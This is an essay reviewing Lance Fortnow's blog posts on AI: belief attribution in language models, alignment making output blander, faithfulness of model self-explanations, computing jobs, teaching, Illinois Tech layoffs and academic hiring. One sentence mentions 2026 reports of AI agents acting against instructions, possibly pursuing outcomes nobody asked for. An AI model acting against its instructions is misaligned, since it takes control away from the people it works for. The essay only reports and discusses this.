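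Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested part of it. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and some about what to do. If a model acts on a belief, a single number z between 0 and 1 should account for all its answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the test assumed that

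logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α_j and β_j are the same for every case. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and predicted the others. For highly capable models the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were much worse for weaker models. For the best models they remained accurate even on kinds of instruction and subject areas that had played no part in fitting the formula.

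So ascribing beliefs to the best models helps predict what they do, and it helps more as models improve, which favours Dennett's approach over Fortnow's. But the study didn't test for desires. Many of its questions told the model what the payoffs were, and a model can act sensibly on payoffs it is given without having goals of its own. In 2026 developers reported cases of AI agents acting against instructions. Fortnow can attribute these to flawed training and careless trust, while Yudkowsky and Soares can attribute them to systems pursuing outcomes nobody asked for.

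### Trust in machines

Fortnow did not explain what he meant by misplaced trust, but a post from the week before shows how hard it is to know when trust is justified. In *Self-Driving Cars* (2025) he described riding in an Uber whose driver let Tesla's software do all the driving, and an earlier ride in a driverless Waymo in San Francisco. When the Waymo stopped for jaywalkers, the car behind it honked. "Who are you honking at?" Fortnow wrote. "It's a Waymo." Both rides felt safer to him than the average Uber driver, and he insisted that self-driving "really is safer", noting that crashes by human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States.

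That figure amounts to a little over one death per hundred million miles, since Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, August 2026) reported on the lessons of Waymo's first 200 million autonomous miles. Human drivers would cause two or three deaths over that distance, too few to compare death rates reliably. Less serious crashes are common enough to compare, and comparing them is a better basis for trust than how a ride feels. Fortnow expected robotaxis to provide the vast majority of ride-share trips by the end of the decade, with cars without steering wheels soon after.

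The intentional stance may cause misplaced trust. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people instinctively ascribe beliefs and feelings to anything that can converse with them, and that this is dangerous with LLMs because they have neither. One can accept this warning and still use the stance to predict what a model will do, just as a chess player can ask what the computer "wants" without confiding in it.

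### The Comics Code

Fortnow's earlier post *Comic Book Alignment* (2023) is about what we lose when we try to give AI the right values. (The author was in college in the 1980s, which points to Fortnow, since Gasarch was admitted to graduate school in 1980.) In 1954, after congressional hearings and a book by the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, American comic publishers created the Comics Code Authority to police themselves. Its code banned explicit violence and sexual content and promoted a positive portrayal of authority, and most newsstands and retailers would not sell a comic without its seal. Fortnow remembered the comics of the 1970s as mostly bland and gave them up in high school, but series such as *Watchmen*, which ignored the code, brought him back. He admitted that the parallel with language models was not direct, but he thought that anyone who imposes a set of values on them "will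 get blander, less interesting output".

Later measurements partly support his view. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor of OLMo-2 models as they wrote stories, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point. Developers usually train a model first to imitate example answers and then to favour the better of two answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, imitation training cut the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the cuts were 14.9% and 25.6%. The stories became more predictable, but much of the drop came from imitation training, which teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to respect values.

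Preference training can also reduce variety when no values are at stake. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard methods greatly over-represent the majority's preference. Suppose a model uses two synonyms equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. The methods penalize moving away from the original model, with a strength β. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the first word by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 1, the model would use it 60% of the time, matching people's preferences. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model would use it about 98% of the time. Unlike the Comics Code, which made comics bland by banning things, this training reduces variety without banning either word.

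Other results suggest that Fortnow's "will" is too strong. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that the sameness is already latent in models before alignment, and that training amplifies it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are too varied, and further fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the variety of the target text whether it starts with too much or too little. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted differences between answers only when they mattered for the task. By that measure, variety in a Llama model did not collapse after preference training and sometimes increased. Fortnow was right to warn of a loss, at least for fiction, but its size depends on how developers train a model and which differences one counts.

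### Asking a program why

In 2025 Fortnow wanted AI explained by mechanism rather than metaphor. In 2023 he had proposed asking the machine for its reasons, an idea that grew out of *Understanding Machine Learning* (2017). There he argued that P = NP would make programs harder to understand. One could quickly find the smallest circuit for, say, the travelling salesman problem, "but you would have no clue why that circuit works". The complexity theorist Ryan Williams replied that one could also find the shortest proof that the circuit is correct, which software could check even though a person might not follow it. When someone objected that such proofs may be too long to be feasible, the answer was that if P = NP, one could find short explanations whenever they exist.

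In *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), Fortnow dropped that condition and wrote that if P = NP, you could answer any question about how the circuit works. He added that learning algorithms had become powerful enough to apply Williams's idea to themselves. His example was a Hungarian obituary of the mathematician Vera Sós. Hungarian pronouns have no gender, and Google Translate referred to Sós as a man. Fortnow gave the translation to ChatGPT, which used female pronouns. When he asked why, it answered that Vera is a feminine name. He concluded that we should perhaps seek stronger algorithms that can explain themselves.

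Williams's proposal was attractive because software can check a proof, but nothing comparable confirms that ChatGPT chose the pronoun because of the name. A commenter asked how Fortnow knew that the explanation was not "merely more statistical language parroting". Someone, apparently Fortnow, admitted some circular reasoning in reply and said that the best one could hope for was "an overly simplified view of its reasoning". ChatGPT's answer also gave a purpose for its choice, "to maintain clarity". Fortnow accepted an explanation in terms of what the program knew and aimed at, and so took the intentional stance he would later reject.

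*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests such explanations by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the change. A faithful explanation mentions the change if and only if it altered the decision. Fortnow could have replaced "Vera" with a man's name. If the pronouns had changed and ChatGPT had cited the new name, its original answer would be more credible. If he had written only "V. Sós" and the pronouns had stayed female, that would mean ChatGPT had some other clue, perhaps from text about her in its training data.

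His second example is less favourable than he thought. In *Translation in Context*, a post from March 2024, he compared translations of an Italian news story about a night at La Scala. In Google Translate's version, a phone fell from the stage and hit a spectator in the front row. In ChatGPT's version it fell from a box, which makes more sense, since a phone falling from the stage would have had to clear the orchestra pit. *Palco* means "box" but can be short for *palcoscenico*, "stage". The spectator then shouted "Ti denuncio", which Google translated as "I'll report you" and ChatGPT as "I'll sue you". ChatGPT explained that the verb means "to report" or "to denounce", which supports Google's version better than its own.

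Newer research offers some support for Fortnow's hope. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models and found that a model's explanation of its own answer often helps to predict its behaviour. It helps more than an explanation from another model that gave the same answer, even a stronger one. So a model seems to have some knowledge of itself that other models lack, and using a stronger model, as Fortnow recommended, doesn't make up for that.

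But an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the computation behind it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, and that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) points out that a model's description of itself might be true only because the model learned it separately. The study therefore trained models to choose according to hidden preferences, then compared the internal mechanisms behind their choices with those behind their self-descriptions. There is some evidence that these mechanisms can be linked. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models learned to explain themselves from a fixed set of explanations while their behaviour drifted, and their explanations came to match the new behaviour better than the training explanations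 did. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on indirect tests whose results can vary with the task and the model.

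## Teaching, computing jobs and academic careers

Every fall Fortnow posts a forecast of the faculty job market for theoretical computer scientists. He assumes that when technology companies hire, more students choose computer science, and universities then need more people to teach them. Since 2023 he has been trying to work out how AI affects this process.

### From record hiring to falling enrolment

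In *A Strange Hiring Season* (March 2023), Fortnow reported that computer science had plenty of both candidates and jobs, a combination last found in the early 1980s. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft were laying people off or had frozen hiring, so PhDs who might have gone to industry were applying to universities instead. "ML-mania" was bringing in students, and US universities had a record number of open faculty positions in computing. Fortnow had not predicted this in his fall forecast, which he wrote before ChatGPT came out. He advised applicants to make their research relevant to machine learning, or at least to offer to teach it.

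Seven weeks later, with enrolment still at record levels, he wrote in *Winter is Coming* (2023) that he feared "a computer science winter". In 2016 he had predicted that demand for computer science students would hold until "we automate ourselves out of a job". Now people with little knowledge of the subject could use AI tools, and GitHub Copilot was making programming much easier. This reminded him of 2005, when enrolment was last low. He thought computing had become a commodity then, and many potential students believed (mostly wrongly) that all the jobs were going to India. Students might now believe that the jobs were going to AI. He wanted departments to rebuild their degrees around data, or create new ones, and to teach responsible AI "without fighting the future".

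One commenter objected that computer scientists would be the last to lose their relevance because they design the AI. Someone, presumably Fortnow, replied that you could have said the same about the internet in 2005, yet there was little excitement until cloud and mobile computing arrived. That is a fair answer about enrolment, because a field can matter a great deal without appealing to eighteen-year-olds.

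By March 2024 computing jobs were getting scarcer, and in *The Softening of Computing Jobs* (2024) Fortnow gave four reasons. Elon Musk had cut about 80% of Twitter's staff and the site still worked, which made other companies wonder how many developers they needed. Universities had expanded their programs just as companies were shedding the people they had over-hired during the pandemic. Elections, wars and interest rates made employers cautious. Finally, AI tools were already making programmers more productive. Fortnow expected the uncertainty to lift and the supply of workers to correct itself, possibly through a drop in majors. He thought AI's effect on tech jobs, and on all others, would take "years if not decades to play out". Almost everyone he talked to thought AI would not dramatically change their own career, and he said they were wrong.

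That October, in *Fall Jobs Post 2024* (2024), he was gloomier. He wrote that nearly all computer science graduates had found jobs in the field two years earlier, but many were now struggling. He expected fewer majors and then fewer faculty positions, and saw the first signs that year. He quoted this forecast in *Fall Jobs Post 2025* (2025). The job market for graduates was much worse by then, but some departments were still catching up on hiring. In December 2025 he noted a drop in computer science enrolments, and in November 2026 he wrote that undergraduate enrolment was declining along with the job market. He gave no figures either time.

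Computer science did lose students, though not quite as Fortnow had imagined. He had feared that they would find computing dull, but Gasarch wrote in August 2026 that students want to take machine learning because it sounds both interesting and employable. Many departments have created AI majors, as Fortnow had recommended, and some of the students missing from computer science may have enrolled in those.

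It is harder to say how much of the weak job market is due to AI, because employers may be cutting jobs before AI can do them. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives. In it, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made low or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. In 2024, Fortnow listed AI and uncertainty as separate causes, though he noted that AI adds to uncertainty. The survey suggests that the uncertainty AI added mattered more than its productivity gains, at least at that stage. A commenter on his 2024 post had complained that executives were "oversold on the power of AI".

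Programmers disagreed about those gains too. In *Does ChatGPT really help programmers?* (2025), Gasarch published an exchange between two of them. "Alice", who supports developers in industry, asked a language model for code to import a file whose columns could come in any order, and its first two answers ignored that requirement. "Bob", who owns a small software company, had used one to reorganize very old code in half a day instead of a week. Alice wanted small edits that fitted the rest of her program, while Bob handed whole units to the model. If both accounts are accurate, the savings depended heavily on the kind of work, and employers would probably find it hard to predict how many developers they could do without.

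### Teaching theory again

After stepping down as dean, Fortnow taught Introduction to Theory of Computation in fall 2025, for the first time since 2016. In *AI and Intro Theory*, he wrote that he could no longer think of problems that undergraduates could solve and AI could not. He therefore graded homework on completion rather than correctness, so that students who wanted to try hard would not feel they needed AI to get full credit. He also moved his exams into the classroom, with a proctor and no electronics. He would rather have kept take-home exams, but "I just cannot do it anymore". As a result of these changes, students are not graded on whether they can solve problems that take a weekend of thought.

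Most of the mathematics stayed, but he changed how he taught NP-completeness. The standard 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson has a cartoon in which an employee tells his boss that he can't find a fast algorithm, but neither can a long line of famous people. Students learned from it that they could stop once they had shown a problem to be NP-complete. Fortnow now presents NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, which brings the idea of Optiland into his teaching. He also thinks Rice's theorem feels different now. Despite the theorem's general limits, programmers used to know how most well-designed programs worked, but we can mostly study neural networks only through their inputs and outputs.

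He has less to say about why students should still learn proofs. The blog's dialogue *Why read proofs anymore?*, which Fortnow and Gasarch based loosely on a dinner conversation in November 2026, comes closest to an answer. BILL says that children should know their times tables even though they have calculators, and that we should likewise know how to prove simple things. LANCE agrees and adds "maybe a few tougher things as well", but neither specifies how difficult those should be.

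Fortnow himself also used AI for the course, to format his lecture notes and check his assignments. After grading the midterms, he had it grade a few, and its scores were close to his. ChatGPT once sent him, without being asked, an intuitive explanation of the switching lemma, a theorem used to show what shallow circuits can't compute, and he taught that explanation in class.

In 1985 Fortnow's doctoral adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him Johan Håstad's handwritten manuscript of that lemma to read. As Fortnow recalled in *Reading Messy Proofs*, posted in October 2026, he spent many hours on the notation and the conditional probabilities until he felt he had checked every step. When Fortnow began to present the proof, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. Fortnow wrote that he "had nothing." He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote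 a different proof.

With ChatGPT, he now had what Sipser had asked for. Students can get the same help whenever they like, and Fortnow reported that they turn to AI before they come to office hours. But he also quoted the theorist Noam Nisan, who told him that a badly written proof leads to better understanding because you have to work out the details yourself. Fortnow answered "perhaps" and warned authors not to use this as an excuse. If Nisan is right, students may learn less from a tutor that removes every difficulty.

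### Teaching assistants and PhD students

In December 2022, Fortnow guessed that AI would provide individual tutors within five to ten years. He returned to the subject in *The Future of Teaching Assistants* (2025), which begins with a 2016 TEDx talk by Ashok Goel of Georgia Tech. Goel taught a large online course on AI in which students posted questions to a forum. Without telling them, he had a program answer some of the questions under the name Jill Watson. The program was built on IBM's Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered only administrative questions, while human assistants handled those about course content. Most students were surprised to learn that Jill Watson was a program. Goel hoped that such programs would one day give every student personal attention.

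Fortnow wrote that by November 2025 AI could answer questions about content "pretty well for nearly every undergraduate course" and could grade assignments and exams. He linked to an experiment in which an AI tutor did better than active learning in class. A commenter called this misleading, because the experiment covered two weeks of a course at Harvard and left out homework, exams and projects. The experiment is some evidence that AI can teach a lesson well, but the limitation is serious. A course also has to get students to practise over several months, and they are most tempted to use AI for that work.

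Fortnow would keep human teaching assistants to lead recitation sections and labs, and to provide "a human connection with a student that no computer could". (When a reader asked whether a language model had written the paragraph containing these words, Fortnow said no, but admitted that it did sound like one.) Assistantships also train future academics and pay for graduate students, especially in the humanities and social sciences, where grants are scarce. He asked how anyone could argue for as many assistants as in 2016 when budgets are tight, but did not answer. A university that saves money on assistants also loses some of its PhD students, which makes the question harder.

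Two months earlier he had considered whether AI might replace PhD students, and in 2024 he had given a TEDx talk called *The Death of Expertise*. When OpenAI's Sam Altman said in August 2025 that using GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert", Fortnow tried to define the phrase in *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025). He proposed that it means being able to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programs test this with an oral exam on a list of papers, so he gave GPT-5 such an exam. He chose two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic method of finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. One showed that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't. Both can be right, because Dijkstra's algorithm also sorts the points by distance, and a method that only has to find the distances can skip the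 sorting. GPT-5's answers were more technical than he would have liked, but he thought it would probably have passed. He added that a good student may work harder to get an intuitive idea of the paper, the part he had missed in 1985.

The first commenter pointed out that oral exams work for people because people can't remember a lot of material without understanding it. A language model may not have this limitation, so its passing is weaker evidence that it understands. Others said that a system that gets long multiplications wrong can't understand mathematics. A reply, which another reader took to be Fortnow's, addressed only the multiplication objection, saying that most PhD students would also fail to multiply large numbers in their heads and that we let them use calculators.

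Fortnow thought that passing the exam was not enough, because a PhD requires original research and he had not managed to get any language model to make real progress on an open question. He concluded that the models might have PhD-level expertise but couldn't replace the students who do the research. *Learning the Mathematical Process*, a December 2025 post that appears to be his, offers a possible reason. Papers contain theorems and proofs but rarely the false steps along the way, so AI had little to learn from. The post describes sometimes spending weeks on a theorem and writing up only the last day's work, and suggests that machines might need "a grad school slog" of their own. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, so proving new theorems is no longer enough to set PhD students apart from AI.

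### The layoffs at Illinois Tech

In December 2024 Fortnow predicted "a perfect storm for US higher education", combining a new administration, AI, money troubles and the demographic cliff (the fall in US births around 2008, which would soon mean fewer eighteen-year-olds). On 12 August 2026 he wrote in *Unexpected Unemployment* that it was the first day of his life without a job. Illinois Tech had declared "financial exigency", which allows a university to eliminate tenured positions, and had cut about 160 other staff and faculty, both tenured and untenured.

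He mostly blamed a large drop in foreign graduate students. He attributed the drop to visa changes, anti-American feeling, better opportunities in other countries, and a weaker job market for people with new master's degrees, "partly due to artificial intelligence". He also included AI in a longer list of universities' troubles, writing that it is "changing how and why we teach". In March 2024 he had advised job seekers to consider a master's degree while they waited for the market to improve, but by 2026 the market for people with those degrees had weakened too. Foreign students who would pay full tuition in the hope of an American job have good reason to stay away when such jobs are scarce, whatever the visa rules.

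In *IIT is the canary in the coalmine* (2026), Gasarch reported, using data he got from ChatGPT, that Illinois Tech had 8,838 students in 2024, of whom 4,596 (52%) were international. For 2025 he gave 7,502 students, of whom 2,141 (42%) were international. His readers noticed that the 2025 figures don't agree, since 2,141 is 29% of 7,502 and 42% would be about 3,150. If the count is right, international enrolment fell by more than half in a year and American enrolment rose by 26%. If the percentage is right, international enrolment fell by about 31% and American enrolment rose by less than 3%, which is more plausible. Either way, only international enrolment fell, so the demographic cliff can't explain the loss. In his 2025 jobs post, Fortnow had mentioned a projected nationwide drop of 30 to 40% in *incoming* international students. Illinois Tech's intake must have fallen further for its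 total international enrolment to drop that much in a year.

The last commenter on the layoff post asked people to stop blaming international students. The commenter argued that every other university faced the same problems without laying off tenured faculty in all departments, so the cause had to be mismanagement or a wish to get rid of expensive researchers. But universities differ in their reserves and in how much they depend on foreign students, which weakens the argument. About half of Illinois Tech's students came from abroad, and other commenters put its endowment at $264 million and Yale's at $44 billion. One of them gave Illinois Tech's revenue as $449 million and its expenses as $458 million. If those numbers are right, the deficit was about 2% of spending, and it is reasonable to ask whether the university needed to cut so many people. Fortnow listed administrative bloat among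 universities' troubles but blamed it on expanding regulations, and he did not accuse Illinois Tech's leaders of anything.

He wrote that Illinois Tech was among the first technical research universities to eliminate tenured positions, "but it won't be the last". When a reader asked whether elite universities might do the same, another reader said that their endowments would protect them for a while.

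### Hiring and judging theorists

Fortnow expected a similar divide in hiring. In *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (11 November 2026), he wrote that falling enrolment "should crater demand for CS professors", but he saw quite a few departments advertising several positions each, perhaps because deans think new AI programs will need more teachers. The fall in demand was the part of his 2024 forecast that had not come true, at least at universities that still had money. Most of the hiring was at state flagships and places with large endowments, while many others had cut back or frozen hiring. He thought the strongest theorists would still find good positions, and that a candidate might find it easier to get a job at a top university than at a middling one. He told applicants to discuss AI in both their research and their teaching statements. He doubted that universities would use AI to cut their costs.

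Those departments will have to choose between people whose papers AI may have helped to write. Fortnow was criticizing how they choose before this problem arose. *Peer Review*, a March 2023 post with no byline but on one of his usual themes, argues that departments judge researchers by how many papers they get into major conferences, and that because acceptance is partly random, researchers do better to submit many small papers than to work on one strong result.

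Even so, he welcomed the idea of AI writing up small results. In November 2025 the philosopher Eamon Duede argued in a talk that if AI makes papers easier to write, researchers will publish minor results they would once have left alone, and that this would be bad for science. Fortnow was less sure, and wrote in *The Little Theorems* (2025), "Let's get the little results out there." He thought we could sort them out later, probably with the same AI. A referee had once asked him to cite a source for an easy fact about counting problems. He could not find out who had first proved it, so he cited a paper that mentioned the fact without claiming it. Researchers still frowned on using AI to write most of a paper, but he thought they might make an exception for papers that nobody would otherwise write.

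In October 2026 he did this himself. He noticed that a new result by six other researchers answered a question about random oracles he had wondered about in the 1990s. Working out the details would have taken him a long time, so he had Claude write them up.

A flood of small papers does little harm if people only search them for facts, but it does more when departments count them. In *How Will We Judge?*, posted on 19 November, Fortnow wrote that AI would certainly lead to more papers, and asked whether departments would end up rewarding "good prompting and access to the pricier AI models". Theorists list authors alphabetically, so it was already hard to know who had done what. Many papers now disclose how the authors used AI, but once hiring committees rely on these statements, people will word them to their own advantage. Recommendation letters might help, but many now seem to be AI-generated.

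A company could delay hiring until it had a better idea of what AI will do in research, but academic departments tend to fill a position when they have one, because it may be gone the next year. Fortnow suggested that AI could read applications more thoroughly than professors do, especially applications from less familiar universities, and could interview candidates about their own papers. He suspected that departments would be queasy about this.

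Instead he recommended guidelines that a group of theory faculty had drawn up in response to a report from a Simons Institute working group. Under these guidelines, departments would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example with a talk at the blackboard. When Fortnow was a department chair, he had asked applicants to upload a single paper, though he wasn't sure anyone always read it. He wondered why theorists had needed AI to make them "finally put quality over quantity".

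The limit of three would reconcile his two positions. Researchers could publish as many little theorems as they liked, but a fourth paper wouldn't improve their chances of a job. The blackboard talk is a version of the exam that Sipser gave him in 1985, and it would expose someone who had only checked the steps. It can't show who had the idea, because a candidate can understand an AI's proof thoroughly without having contributed to it. In October, Gasarch described an extreme case in which AI proves P ≠ NP for him and he rewrites the proof so that people can read it. He asked whether a leading conference should accept the paper and whether he should get the million dollars. He also thought that exposition might matter more if journals and conferences assume that the brilliant ideas came from AI.
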